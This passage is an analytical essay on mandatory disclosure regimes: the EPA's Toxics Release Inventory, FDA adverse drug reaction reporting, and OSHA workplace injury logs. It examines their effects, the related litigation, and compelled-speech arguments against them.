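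The EPA also used inventory data to choose targets for 22 enforcement actions it announced in 1992, and supporters of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments cited the data as evidence for stricter rules. This supports the Johnson Wax official's view. "Publicity alone" accurately describes what section 313 does, but companies also had reason to cut emissions before the published figures drew regulators' attention.

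Economists disagree about whether the government needed to intervene. Tietenberg and Wheeler, whom Dudley quotes, argue that polluters know the most about their own emissions and are unlikely to tell the people affected unless someone presses them. Dudley, then at the Mercatus Center, a research center generally skeptical of regulation, replies that information costs money to produce, that more of it can confuse people, and that other laws already regulate the listed chemicals. Tietenberg and Wheeler seem to have the better argument on the basic need for reports, because neighbors can't get the data elsewhere when only the plant has it. Dudley's objection is stronger against lowering a threshold from 25,000 pounds to 100, where each added report provides less new information.

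### Did releases fall?

The EPA released the first national data in June 1989. James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), tested whether investors learned from them. His event study estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the stock market and measured how far they departed from that pattern when the data came out. Companies with inventory reports lost a statistically significant average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. Hamilton also found that newspapers were more likely to write about companies with larger figures in the inventory.

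A loss of $4.1 million is small for a company worth billions, and a one-day fall in share prices can't show that companies later polluted less. The fall does suggest that the reports contained information that was new even to investors, who had a financial interest in knowing about a company's liabilities.

Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, in *Information as Regulation* (1997), found that companies whose shares had fallen the most after the announcement went on to reduce their reported emissions more than others in their industries. But Madhu Khanna and colleagues, in *Toxics Release Information* (1998), found that losses in stock value led chemical companies to release less waste at their plants and transfer more to other sites, with a negligible effect on the total. Sending waste to a treatment plant may well be better than letting it evaporate, but it doesn't reduce the amount produced.

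According to Abell, 22,569 facilities nationwide reported 5.7 billion pounds of releases and transfers in 1989, down 19 percent from 1987. Nearly 60 percent of the reduction came from 127 facilities. The EPA later claimed that the totals had fallen 54.5 percent since the program began, counting only the industries and chemicals that the inventory had covered throughout.

It is hard to say how much of this the inventory caused. Every covered plant began reporting at about the same time, so there is no similar group of non-reporting plants to compare them with. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act during the same period. A plant can also lower its reported releases by changing how it estimates them.

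Scott de Marchi and Hamilton examined that last possibility in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006). They compared trends in reported air emissions with concentrations measured by EPA monitors and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in the measurements. They also applied Benford's law, which says that in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30 percent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern.

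Neither test proves that companies lied, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, and honest engineers who round their estimates can disturb the pattern of first digits. But the results are a good reason not to read the 54.5 percent as a measured fall in pollution. There is fairly strong evidence that publication affected companies, but much weaker evidence on how much cleaner the air became.

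### Pounds and risk

Critics also complain that reporting releases in pounds misleads people about danger. A small release of a potent carcinogen can be far more harmful than a large release of a mild irritant, and a chemical released from a tall stack in the desert may reach almost nobody. Dudley imagines neighbors learning that a plant emits acetaldehyde, benzaldehyde, caffeic acid and several other substances with alarming names, all of which occur naturally in fresh fruit. When the EPA lowered the reporting threshold for dioxins, it chose to keep reporting by weight rather than adopt a measure based on risk, although it admitted that weights would not let communities evaluate the risk.

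The complaint is right that pounds don't show the risk to health. Abell, who is much friendlier to the program, also lists missing health information among its main defects. But a reported risk would depend on the chemical's toxicity, the local weather, and how many people live nearby and for how long, and companies would dispute every one of these. Weights are less useful to neighbors but much easier to defend as facts.

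A company that considers its figure misleading can also explain it publicly. Section 313 doesn't stop it from saying that a chemical breaks down quickly or that its emissions have halved. The chairman of Du Pont advised the industry to do roughly this, and to persuade people that the releases were "not of crisis proportion". This is only a partial remedy, because some readers of the database will never see the explanation. The freedom to explain matters more legally, because the company doesn't have to call its own plant dangerous and can still argue that it is safe. The word "toxic" in the inventory's name comes from Congress, and the EPA decides which chemicals it applies to.

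### What companies took to court

The first right-to-know lawsuits concerned state laws older than the inventory. Manufacturers argued that these laws conflicted with a federal workplace rule on informing employees about dangerous chemicals and would expose trade secrets. Wolf reports that federal courts largely held that the federal rule overrode the state laws. But in *New Jersey State Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey* (1985) and *Manufacturers Association of Tri-County v. Knepper* (1986), the federal appeals court covering New Jersey and Pennsylvania held that, in manufacturing, the rule displaced state requirements meant mainly to protect workers but not those meant to inform the community about environmental hazards.

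Congress avoided most of this trouble by stating in the 1986 act that the act does not override state or local law. Businesses would have preferred a single national standard because they feared having to file a different form in every state. By 1996 only the Ohio Supreme Court had ruled on whether the act overrides state law, and it let Ohio keep its additional reporting requirements.

In 1994 the EPA nearly doubled the list to more than 600 chemicals, and trade groups sued over its choices. A federal district court ruled for the agency in April 1996, holding that its decision to list certain chemicals did not violate the act's procedural requirements, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *National Oilseed Processors Ass'n v. Browner* (1996).

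A company that fights a listing is partly objecting to the government's description of its chemical as toxic, which is close to a free speech complaint. But it can seek removal under the statute, which is easier than persuading a judge that the whole inventory is unconstitutional. The EPA must have sufficient evidence that a chemical meets one of the statute's criteria, such as causing cancer, and anyone who disagrees can petition to remove it. The agency then has 180 days to start the removal process or explain its refusal.

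None of the rulings described here rests on the First Amendment. Wolf's catalog of the objections that businesses and their lawyers raised in the program's early years is the best indication of what industry was thinking. It covers paperwork, trade secrets, citizen lawsuits, damages claims from people exposed to chemicals, conflicting state rules and public panic, but not compelled speech. The lawyers took section 313 seriously, and one called it the "nuclear bomb" of the act, so the omission suggests that industry did not regard the form as speech, or did not expect a court to. Someone may still have made a First Amendment argument in a brief, then or later.

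Companies also had some success outside the courts. In 1992 the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, petitioned the EPA to exempt small companies with low emissions, claiming this would save nearly $331 million a year. The EPA later adopted a rule to reduce the reporting burden, but Congress undid it in 2009, according to the EPA's *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities*.

### The inventory in 2026

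The inventory is still growing, partly because Congress has taken some of the decisions away from the EPA. A defense act for fiscal year 2020 requires the agency to add certain PFAS each year. PFAS are industrial chemicals that break down very slowly in the environment and the human body. National Law Review's *EPA Adds PFHxS-Na to Toxics Release Inventory* reports seven additions in 2024 and nine in 2025. In February 2026 the agency added one more, with a reporting threshold of 100 pounds, bringing the number of listed PFAS to 206. The first reports on it are due in July 2027. In the EPA's announcement of the rule (EPA, 2026), a senior official said that communities "have the right to know" about chemicals released in their neighborhoods. Also in February 2026, the same administration proposed ending neighbors' right to request information from plants with accident plans.

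Larger additions have been slower. In October 2024 the EPA proposed adding 16 individual PFAS and 15 PFAS categories to the list, and in April 2026 it still described the additions as proposed.

The EPA has meanwhile cut back on explaining what pollution figures mean for health. For more than two decades, it published estimates of cancer risk from air pollution in a national data set separate from the inventory. Mulkey (2026) reports in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that the latest update omits these estimates, although the EPA still releases the raw pollution figures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had used EPA findings to identify 23 medical equipment sterilization plants whose ethylene oxide emissions raise the cancer risk nearby. In 2021, the EPA extended inventory reporting for that chemical to 29 additional facilities. People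 who live near one of them can look up how many pounds it released, but they will have a harder time finding out how those emissions affect their cancer risk.

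## Reports of harmful drug reactions

A drug company mostly passes on reports from other people, usually doctors or patients who suspect that a medicine did harm, whereas a factory reports its own emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory. The drug company must send these reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) even if it thinks the medicine did not contribute to the injury.

The FDA needs these reports because trials miss rare reactions. If a drug harms one patient in 20,000, a trial of 3,000 people will most likely contain no cases. The first cases will turn up after approval, among doctors who don't know about each other's cases.

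### What a company must report

The main rule for approved drugs is 21 CFR 314.80, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, which dates from 1985. It covers any adverse event associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". This includes overdoses, drug abuse, withdrawal symptoms and a drug's failure to work as expected.

The deadline depends on whether the event is serious and whether it is unexpected. An event is serious if the patient dies, is at immediate risk of dying, is hospitalized or has to stay in the hospital longer, suffers a lasting or significant disability, or has a child with a birth defect. Other important medical events may count if, on "appropriate medical judgment", the patient might need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. The FDA gives the example of convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay.

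An event is "unexpected" if the drug's current label does not list it, even if pharmacologists could have predicted it, or if it is more severe or more specific than the label describes. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis, a case in which liver tissue dies is unexpected.

| What happened | How the company learned of it | What it files |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected | A doctor, a patient or a published case, in any country | A report within 15 calendar days |
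| Serious and unexpected | A study of the marketed drug | A report within 15 calendar days, if the company concludes there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug was the cause |
| Any other adverse event | A doctor or patient in the United States | A report in the next periodic batch |
| Any other adverse event | A study, a journal or foreign sales | No periodic report |

The 15 days run from the day the company first receives the information. The company must investigate, and it has another 15 days to report anything new it learns. Periodic reports are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that. They include a narrative summary and analysis, and a history of what the company has done about adverse events, such as changing the label. The company must keep its records for ten years.

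### From a patient to a label

Suppose a woman takes a new migraine tablet whose label warns of raised liver enzymes, often a mild sign of liver trouble. Three weeks later she is in the hospital because part of her liver has died. Her doctor calls the manufacturer on March 2. The reaction counts as serious because it put her in the hospital, and as unexpected because it is much worse than what the label describes, so the manufacturer must report it to the FDA by March 17.

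The patient had also been taking large doses of acetaminophen, a common painkiller that can destroy the liver. The company's medical staff may well think the painkiller was to blame, but they still have to report the case. They can list the painkiller in the form's section for other medicines. The form also covers the patient's age, sex and weight, the dose and dates of treatment, laboratory results, and a short medical narrative. It identifies the patient by a code instead of a name. The staff also report whether the reaction eased when she stopped taking the company's tablets and whether it came back if she started again. Both facts bear directly on the cause, and the staff can give them without offering an opinion.

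The FDA stores the report in a database that codes reactions with a standard medical dictionary, so that analysts can count similar cases from different companies together. One case rarely proves much. Analysts therefore look for reactions that appear unusually often with a particular drug, and a common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

$$PRR = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here *a* is the number of reports about the drug that mention the reaction, and *b* is the number that don't. *c* and *d* are the corresponding counts for all other drugs. Suppose 10 of 500 reports about the migraine tablet (2 percent) mention liver necrosis, compared with 2,000 of a million reports about other drugs (0.2 percent). The ratio is then 10. But if each of the ten cases appears twice because the doctor and the company both reported it, the ratio rises to nearly 20, although no more patients have fallen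 ill.

A 2007 law requires the FDA to screen the database regularly and publish a quarterly list of possible new risks. In *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the FDA stresses that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean the agency has found that the drug causes the problem. If further evaluation links the drug to the risk, the FDA can require a label change, order a program to manage the risk, or collect more data. This process can be slow. In March 2026 the agency was still updating entries on its list for April to June 2025.

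If the FDA adds liver necrosis to the migraine tablet's label, the reaction no longer counts as "unexpected". The company can then put most later cases in its periodic reports instead of sending each one within 15 days.

### Reporting an event without admitting fault

The last paragraph of the FDA's rule protects companies that file reports. A report does not "necessarily reflect a conclusion" by the company or the FDA that it is an admission that the drug caused or contributed to the harm. The company "need not admit, and may deny" that the report is such an admission.

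In November 1997, Congress put similar wording into a statute, 21 U.S.C. 379v (*Safety report disclaimers*, FindLaw). The statute also covers foods, medical devices, dietary supplements and cosmetics, and it applies both when a company submits a report and when the government releases one. It would remain in force even if the FDA repealed its own rule, because only Congress can repeal a statute.

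The clause matters most if the woman with liver damage sues. A plaintiff can usually use a company's own statements against it, and her lawyer would want to tell the jury that the company itself reported the tablet to the government, on an official form with a heading for the "suspect" product. The company can answer that the law required it to report the case whatever the cause. She would then have to prove causation with other evidence, such as medical testimony or studies.

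The clause does not make reports secret or keep them from a jury, so the woman could still try to use earlier reports to show that the company knew about similar injuries and should have warned doctors sooner. The word "necessarily" also limits the protection. If a company doctor had written in the narrative that the tablet destroyed her liver, her lawyer could argue that this was a real conclusion that no rule had required the doctor to state.

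The clause probably helps the FDA too. A company that feared its reports would be treated as admissions would have good reason to investigate every case before filing, and the agency would learn about new dangers later. The clause would be easy to copy into other reporting laws, including those for AI incidents.

It also removes much of the best free speech argument against the duty, that the government is making a company declare its own product harmful. The company only has to tell the FDA that someone reported an injury after taking the drug, which is true even if the drug didn't cause the injury. Unlike with the cancer warning for glyphosate, the company doesn't have to take a side in a scientific dispute.

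However, a disclaimer does not always make compelled speech constitutional. In *Pacific Gas and Electric*, the consumer group had to state that its messages were not the utility's, and California still lost. The drug company has a weaker case than the utility did because it doesn't have to carry anyone else's views. But if a court treated these reports as fully protected speech instead of commercial speech, the company could cite *Riley* against even a factual report, and the government would need a better defense than the disclaimer clause.

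### Where judgment enters

Companies still make several judgments before they file. They decide whether an event that did not lead to a hospital stay was medically important, and whether a reaction is more severe or specific than the label describes. For a case from a study, they also decide whether the drug might have been the cause, so filing a 15-day report on such a case implies some opinion about causation. The analysis in a periodic report also requires opinion.

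These judgments give a company room to play down bad news. An older FDA inspection guide told inspectors to check how companies decide whether a complaint is serious and unexpected, and whether the people deciding are qualified. *Why are there deadly drugs?*, a medical journal article, describes documented incidents in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported. Its example is a dangerous form of high blood pressure in the lungs, a reaction to the diet drug dexfenfluramine.

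The FDA defines "serious" for the purpose of filing, much as the EPA prescribes the weather that companies must assume when they model a chemical accident. A company might object to calling an event "serious" when its own doctors disagree, but it can explain their view in the report's narrative. It would have a stronger objection if the FDA made it publish its judgment to patients.

### What the FDA can withhold

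The FDA can enforce the duty by withdrawing its approval of a drug, which ends legal sales, if the company fails to keep the required records and make the required reports. A company that refused on principle to report could lose all its revenue from the drug, and it would still have to deal with the same agency over its next one.

The duty doesn't depend entirely on approval, because a separate FDA rule requires makers of prescription drugs sold without an approved application to report serious, unexpected events too. Even where reporting is a condition of approval, a court might still strike it down, since the government can't freely make people give up constitutional rights in exchange for a benefit. The FDA's power over approval is therefore stronger as an explanation of why companies comply than as an argument that the duty is constitutional.

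The Star Tribune, a Minnesota newspaper, reported that the FDA can fine companies and, in extreme cases, restrict or withdraw approvals, but rarely does. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills has urged the agency to make an example of at least a couple of the worst offenders.

### Drug makers do go to court over speech

Drug makers have used the First Amendment to challenge regulation. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), data companies and the trade association for brand-name drug makers challenged a Vermont law on prescription records. Pharmacies were selling data on what each doctor prescribed, which drug companies used to plan sales visits. The law barred selling this data for marketing, or using it in marketing, without the doctor's consent. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Kennedy wrote that "speech in aid of pharmaceutical marketing" has First Amendment protection,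 as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. According to the official summary, reprinted in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2011), a state may not burden speech "to tilt public debate in a preferred direction". The Court took the case because federal appeals courts had split over challenges to functionally identical state laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* (2011).

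In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a jury had convicted Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug after he promoted the narcolepsy drug Xyrem for uses the FDA had not approved. The federal appeals court in New York threw out the conviction by two votes to one. Because doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, the court held that the government could not prosecute drug makers or their representatives simply for speech promoting those lawful uses.

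*Sorrell* is better evidence than *Caronia* that the industry is willing to sue, since Caronia was an individual defending himself against a criminal charge. Drug makers also sued when Oregon required reports on prices. So the lack of a well-known challenge to adverse event reporting is unlikely to reflect a general reluctance to litigate. But *Sorrell* and *Caronia* were both about limits on what companies could say or do to sell drugs, so neither is evidence that a company would win if it objected to telling the FDA about an injury.

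### How many reactions reach the FDA

Most harmful reactions never enter a reporting system. Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the number of reactions researchers found through intensive data collection with the number that reached the official system. The median under-reporting rate was 94 percent, so the official system had typically received about six of every 100 reactions the researchers found. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent.

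More serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in general practice. Among studies that made the comparison, the median share that went unreported was 80 percent for more serious reactions and 95 percent for all reactions. In hospitals, the median was 95 percent even for more serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a drug reaction in which large areas of skin die. Canada's reporting program received reports of only 4 percent of the 674 episodes.

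Drug companies are probably not the main cause of underreporting, because they can report only what they hear about, and many doctors and patients tell nobody. Even if 94 percent of reactions go unreported, the remaining reports may be enough to reveal a rare and distinctive reaction, because a handful of similar cases can be alarming when doctors would expect none. But nobody can work out how common a reaction is from the reports alone.

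Companies are more clearly responsible when they file late. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined 1.6 million reports that the FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014. Of these, 160,383 (9.9 percent) missed the 15-day deadline, including 40,464 that involved a death, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. Companies met the deadline for 88.3 percent of deaths and 90.7 percent of other events. The researchers suggested that companies may take longer to verify deaths, but noted that the rules don't allow extra time for this.

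The small gap between deaths and other events doesn't prove that companies were hiding deaths. The total is more troubling, especially since the researchers thought it was probably too low. FDA warning letters had accused some companies of classing serious events as less serious, which would remove them from the 15-day category. Rita Redberg, chief editor of the journal that published the study, blamed the delays partly on the lack of any penalty.

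The most recent large study of late reporting covers medical devices, which have a 30-day reporting deadline. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late or with missing, invalid dates* summarizes the study's findings on more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 13.6 percent of the reports late, and they filed over two-thirds of those more than six months after learning of the event. It is hard to say whether drug companies have improved since 2014, but FDA rules have clearly not solved the problem of late filing.

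Many reports also lack basic details. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* put the overall completeness of FDA drug reports at 30 percent. In an earlier American study it cites, only 41.4 percent of manufacturers' reports included the patient's age and sex, the date of the event and at least one medical term, compared with 86.2 percent of reports that consumers and health professionals sent directly. Manufacturers' reports may be less complete because companies must report nearly everything they hear, even when a patient mentions a reaction on the phone and never answers follow-up questions.

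### Publication in days instead of months

In August 2025, the FDA switched from quarterly to daily publication of reports of harmful drug reactions, according to HealthDay's *FDA now providing daily updates on adverse events* (2025). On March 11, 2026, it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single public site to replace seven databases that together handled about 6 million reports a year. The site first covered drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the FDA planned to add all the other products it regulates by the end of May. The agency expects the system to save about $120 million over five years.

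The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the launch did not change what companies have to submit. They still file with the FDA, which still decides how to publish the reports. But filing has greater practical consequences when anyone can see a report within days, before the FDA has had much time to evaluate it.

The raw numbers are easy to misread. On the day of the launch, the site showed 32.8 million reports on drugs and biological products, of which about 2.9 million involved deaths, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System*. The second figure is not a count of people killed by drugs, because some of the reports are duplicates and many of the patients were already very ill. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* criticizes the site for not showing how many people take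 each drug, which users would need to know to calculate rates or compare two products fairly. News coverage can also produce a burst of reports that looks like a new danger.

A report's short medical narrative might explain that the patient had taken something else, but in August 2025 the public could get these narratives only through freedom of information requests, according to TechTarget's *FDA begins publishing daily adverse drug reports for drugs biologics*. In *FDA AEMS*, a commentary for lawyers who defend companies, Reed Smith warns that plaintiffs' experts could misuse the FDA's data on drug reactions and recommends using the agency's own disclaimers to counter them.

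A drug company can dispute the figures in public, as a factory in the Toxics Release Inventory can. Cosmetics companies have somewhat better protection because federal cosmetics law lets them attach a statement denying that their report is an admission. If the government releases the report, it must include that statement.

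## Workplace injury logs and the free speech claim against publishing them

Under the federal recordkeeping rules (29 CFR Part 1904), an entry in an employer's injury log does not mean that the employer or the worker was at fault, or that anyone broke a safety rule. Drug reaction reports carry a similar disclaimer. For decades the logs mostly stayed at the workplace. In 2016 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a plan to publish much of the data online, and seven trade associations sued, claiming among other things that publication would be compelled speech.

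### What employers record

Congress required the records in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, and OSHA issued its first recordkeeping rules the next year. Employers with ten or fewer employees, and those in certain low-hazard industries, don't have to keep routine records. All other employers must record every work-related death, and any work-related injury or illness that leads to days away from work, restricted duties, a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. For example, a cut that needs stitches goes on the log, but one that needs only a bandage does not. Employers have seven calendar days to make an entry. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears appeals against OSHA citations, applied that limit in a recent case.

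The National Association of Home Builders' *Complaint*, from the trade associations' lawsuit, describes the three forms. Form 300, the log itself, has a line for each case, with the worker's name and job title, the date, the injury, the part of the body, and the object or substance that caused the harm. Form 301 is a longer report on each case, including how the injury happened and who treated it. Form 300A totals the year's cases without naming anyone, and gives the number of employees and the hours they worked. The employer must post Form 300A at the worksite from February 1 to April 30 of the following year.

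The posting rule requires employers to display their own injury totals, though only to people who come to the worksite. Displaying the totals is closer to compelled speech than mailing a form to an agency, but the trade associations did not object to the posting rule.

The hours on Form 300A matter because they turn a count of injuries into a rate:

$$\text{Injury rate} = \frac{N \times 200{,}000}{H}$$

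*N* is the number of recorded cases and *H* is the total hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year (40 hours a week for 50 weeks), so the result is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers. Suppose two warehouses each record six cases. If employees worked 300,000 hours at the first and 1.2 million at the second, the rates are 4 and 1. The counts alone would make the warehouses look equally dangerous.

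Most entries take little judgment. A broken arm on a factory floor, for example, is hard to dispute. Back pain and hearing loss are harder to classify, because work may have caused the condition, made it worse or had nothing to do with it. Even in those cases, the employer doesn't have to say whether its precautions were adequate.

### The earlier fight over inspectors

Employers first went to court over who could see the logs. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* that an OSHA inspector generally needs a warrant to search a workplace if the employer objects. OSHA's rules at the time required employers to show inspectors their injury records on request, and some employers also refused to do this without a warrant.

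In 1987 the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia held in *Brock v. Emerson Electric* that OSHA could not demand employers' injury records without a warrant or an equivalent such as a subpoena, because the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reached much the same conclusion a year later in *McLaughlin v. Kings Island*, which involved an Ohio amusement park.

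These constitutional victories were narrow, because the employers still had to keep the logs and OSHA could still get them by taking an extra step. The decisions are also evidence of how employers saw the duty. Both courts treated the logs as private papers that the government wanted to search, and neither decision rests on free speech, even though *Pacific Gas and Electric* had confirmed companies' right not to speak only a year or two earlier.

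### The plan to publish

In November 2013 OSHA proposed that certain employers send it all three forms electronically. The agency argued that posting each workplace's data online would encourage employers to improve safety "to support their reputations as good places to work or do business with".

OSHA received nearly 2,000 comments, and some commenters warned that employers would discourage workers from reporting injuries in order to look safer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma's *National Association of Home Builders of the United States v. Su* (2024). In response, OSHA's final rule of May 2016 also required employers to have "reasonable" procedures for reporting injuries and gave the agency more power to punish retaliation against workers who used them. OSHA suggested that some popular bonus schemes might now be illegal, such as prize drawings open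 only to workers who had not been hurt, or payments of up to $1,500 if nobody recorded an injury.

Workplaces with 250 or more employees had to submit data from all three forms each year, and smaller ones in designated industries had to submit only the summary. Employers left out workers' names and addresses but had to include the number of employees and hours worked.

Three poultry industry groups made the best practical objection. They argued that the log records injuries regardless of fault, so a high number may be a poor measure of how well an employer runs its safety program, yet OSHA was inviting people to judge employers by it. A meatpacking plant will have more injuries than an accounting firm even if it is very well managed. But this is a reason to compare plants only with others in the same industry, which most readers could do if they had the injury rates.

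### What the speech claim attacked

The home builders, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the poultry groups and two Oklahoma associations sued in federal court in Oklahoma on January 4, 2017. The first of their seven claims was that Congress had let OSHA collect injury records but not publish them. They pointed out that Congress had expressly given the mine safety agency the power to publish such records.

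The sixth claim was that the rule compelled speech. The National Association of Home Builders and its allies quoted *Pacific Gas and Electric* on "the choice of what not to say" and argued that OSHA was forcing employers to give the public confidential business information, such as the total number of employees and the total hours worked. They wrote that the rule "cannot survive any applicable level of constitutional scrutiny", but they didn't explain which level applied or work through any of the tests.

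The challengers objected to publication, not to keeping logs. In the same claim, they acknowledged that Congress had given OSHA limited authority to make employers collect and maintain injury records, and they contrasted this with publication. They did not say that an injury count forced them to express an opinion. The claim's heading refers to publishing injuries and illnesses, but the argument under it mentions only headcounts and hours.

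This makes the claim look more like a complaint about trade secrets than about speech. To show that the figures were sensitive, the associations cited a 2004 case in which OSHA had told a court that releasing information from Form 300A could cause "substantial competitive injury". The associations fairly pointed out that OSHA had changed its mind. But the New York Times had sued for the data and won, so the agency's old position was weaker support than it appeared.

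The claim was also weak because an employer would send the figures to OSHA, which would put them on its own website. Unlike the utility in *Pacific Gas and Electric*, the employer would not have to carry an opponent's message. The figures are also plain facts. Even so, the claim wasn't frivolous, since the remark in *Riley* about publishing filed forms was not a holding. An employer bringing the same claim today could also cite *NIFLA* and the 2021 decision on charities' donor lists, both decided after the suit began.

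### How the claim disappeared

The lawsuit began sixteen days before a change of administration. Several public health and advocacy groups doubted that the new government would defend the rule and asked to join the case to defend it themselves. The judge refused in June 2017 because there was too little evidence that the government would stop defending the rule, according to Public Citizen's *National Ass'n of Homebuilders v. Acosta*. The next month, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's timeline of the litigation, the government asked the court to pause the case while OSHA reconsidered the rule. The court agreed.

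In January 2019 OSHA stopped requiring employers to submit data from Forms 300 and 301. It cited workers' privacy and the risk that publicity would make the records less accurate. It kept the requirement to submit the yearly summary.

The associations then withdrew every claim about electronic filing, including the free speech claim, in the National Association of Home Builders' *First Amended Complaint* (2019), filed on April 1. They kept their objections to the rules on reporting procedures and retaliation, and still relied on only one constitutional provision, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

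The challengers' decision to drop the speech claim is a little surprising, because employers still had to submit Form 300A, which contains the headcounts and hours the challengers had called confidential. They may have dropped the claim because OSHA was by then resisting requests to release the summaries, which made publication seem unlikely soon. If so, they objected to publishing the numbers but could tolerate sending them to the government.

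In March 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma dismissed what remained of the case without deciding whether any of the rules were lawful. The associations had said that "many" or "numerous" members were affected, but an association that sues on behalf of its members must either identify at least one who has been or will be harmed, or show that the rule affects them all. The judge noted that the associations could easily fix this and gave them 45 days to file a new complaint. On May 29, presumably because they had not filed one, the judge entered a final judgment for the government, according to a docket entry in Law360's *National Turkey Federation*.

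The plaintiffs abandoned the compelled speech claim after two years, so no court ruled on it in this case, and the government's eventual victory doesn't show that the claim was wrong. Other employers also sued over the 2016 rule. Associated Builders and Contractors, a construction trade group, says it filed a lawsuit, and a judge in a separate Texas case got OSHA to delay enforcing the provisions on reporting procedures.

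### What OSHA publishes now

While the Oklahoma case was still pending, OSHA changed direction again with *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2023), which brought back the wider filing requirement and extended it to some smaller workplaces. The rule took effect in January 2024, and the first submissions were due on March 2, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Finalizes Rule Requiring Certain Industries to Submit OSHA Forms*. JD Supra's *Final Rule Expanding Submission Requirements for Injury & Illness Data* explains that the yearly summary requirements stayed the same.

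| Rule | Who submits data from Forms 300 and 301 | Who submits Form 300A |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Workplaces with 250 or more employees | Workplaces with 250 or more employees, and those with 20 to 249 in designated industries |
| 2019 | Nobody | As in 2016 |
| 2023 | Workplaces with 100 or more employees in designated industries | As in 2016 |

All three rules apply only to employers that have to keep routine records in the first place.

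Morgan Lewis' *OSHA Releases 'New' Electronic Recordkeeping Regulation* (2023) reports that OSHA again said it intended to post the data online. By then the agency had already begun posting the yearly summaries, after federal judges in two freedom of information cases in 2020 rejected its argument that they were confidential business information. OSHA has since added information about individual cases from 2023 onward, without workers' names. Anyone can now look up a large warehouse and see how many people got hurt there, how many hours its employees worked and, for many cases, what happened.

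The publication that the trade associations called unconstitutional in 2017 is now routine. The free speech argument was still around in 2023, when OSHA gave the First Amendment its own heading in the new rule's discussion of constitutional issues. Associated Builders and Contractors opposed that rule too, arguing that it would do nothing to reduce injuries. The Oklahoma plaintiffs could also have tried to revive the speech claim within the judge's 45 days, which began nine days after the first submissions under the new rule were due, but they did not. They may have thought the claim was weak, or that after the 2020 rulings there was no confidentiality left to protect.

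### The $691 fine

Employers have recently had much more success with an ordinary statutory argument. In December 2021 a pipe ruptured at Exxon Mobil's refinery in Baytown, Texas, and started a fire that burned for eight hours. A technician who was not on the emergency team went into the burning unit twice to help firefighters find the valves feeding the fire. Over the following months, two social workers and two doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder.

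OSHA required employers to record a mental illness if a qualified professional said it was related to work and the employee chose to share that opinion. Exxon decided that the first three people who had diagnosed the technician were not qualified. It accepted that the fourth was qualified but wanted another opinion. The technician refused to see the doctor Exxon chose, so the doctor reviewed his file instead and concluded that he did not have work-related PTSD. Exxon left the case off its log, and OSHA fined it $691.

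Exxon fought the fine up to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and won in July 2026. Writing for the court in *Exxon Mobil Corporation versus Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, Judge Wilson (2026) held that the 1970 act covers only physical illnesses. He noted that Congress had paired "illnesses" with "injuries" and had excluded minor cases by referring to first aid, loss of consciousness and "restriction of work or motion", terms he thought most naturally described physical harm. He also relied on dictionaries from around 1970. The court threw out both the fine and the rule.

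*How a refinery fire ended a 25-year-old national mental health rule* (Guillén, 2026) connects the ruling with the end of *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, and the Fifth Circuit conceded that OSHA's reading "may be plausible" but held that it was not the best one. The New Republic's *The Federal Circuit Court That Doesn't Think Mental Illness Is Real* objects that modern medicine no longer separates mental and physical illness so sharply, and that there is no persuasive evidence that Congress meant to. The court's reading of "restriction of work" seems strained on these facts, since the fourth diagnosis came with a recommendation that the technician stay away from work for another six months.

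Exxon also argued that the rule violated due process, but the court did not need to decide that. The opinion mentions no free speech argument, though few log entries would support one better. Exxon had to record a diagnosis that its own doctor disputed, which is much closer to a contested opinion than a broken arm is. But a company that can defeat a rule by showing that the agency lacked authority has little reason to try a harder constitutional argument. The case also shows that a large company will sometimes go to court over a small fine.

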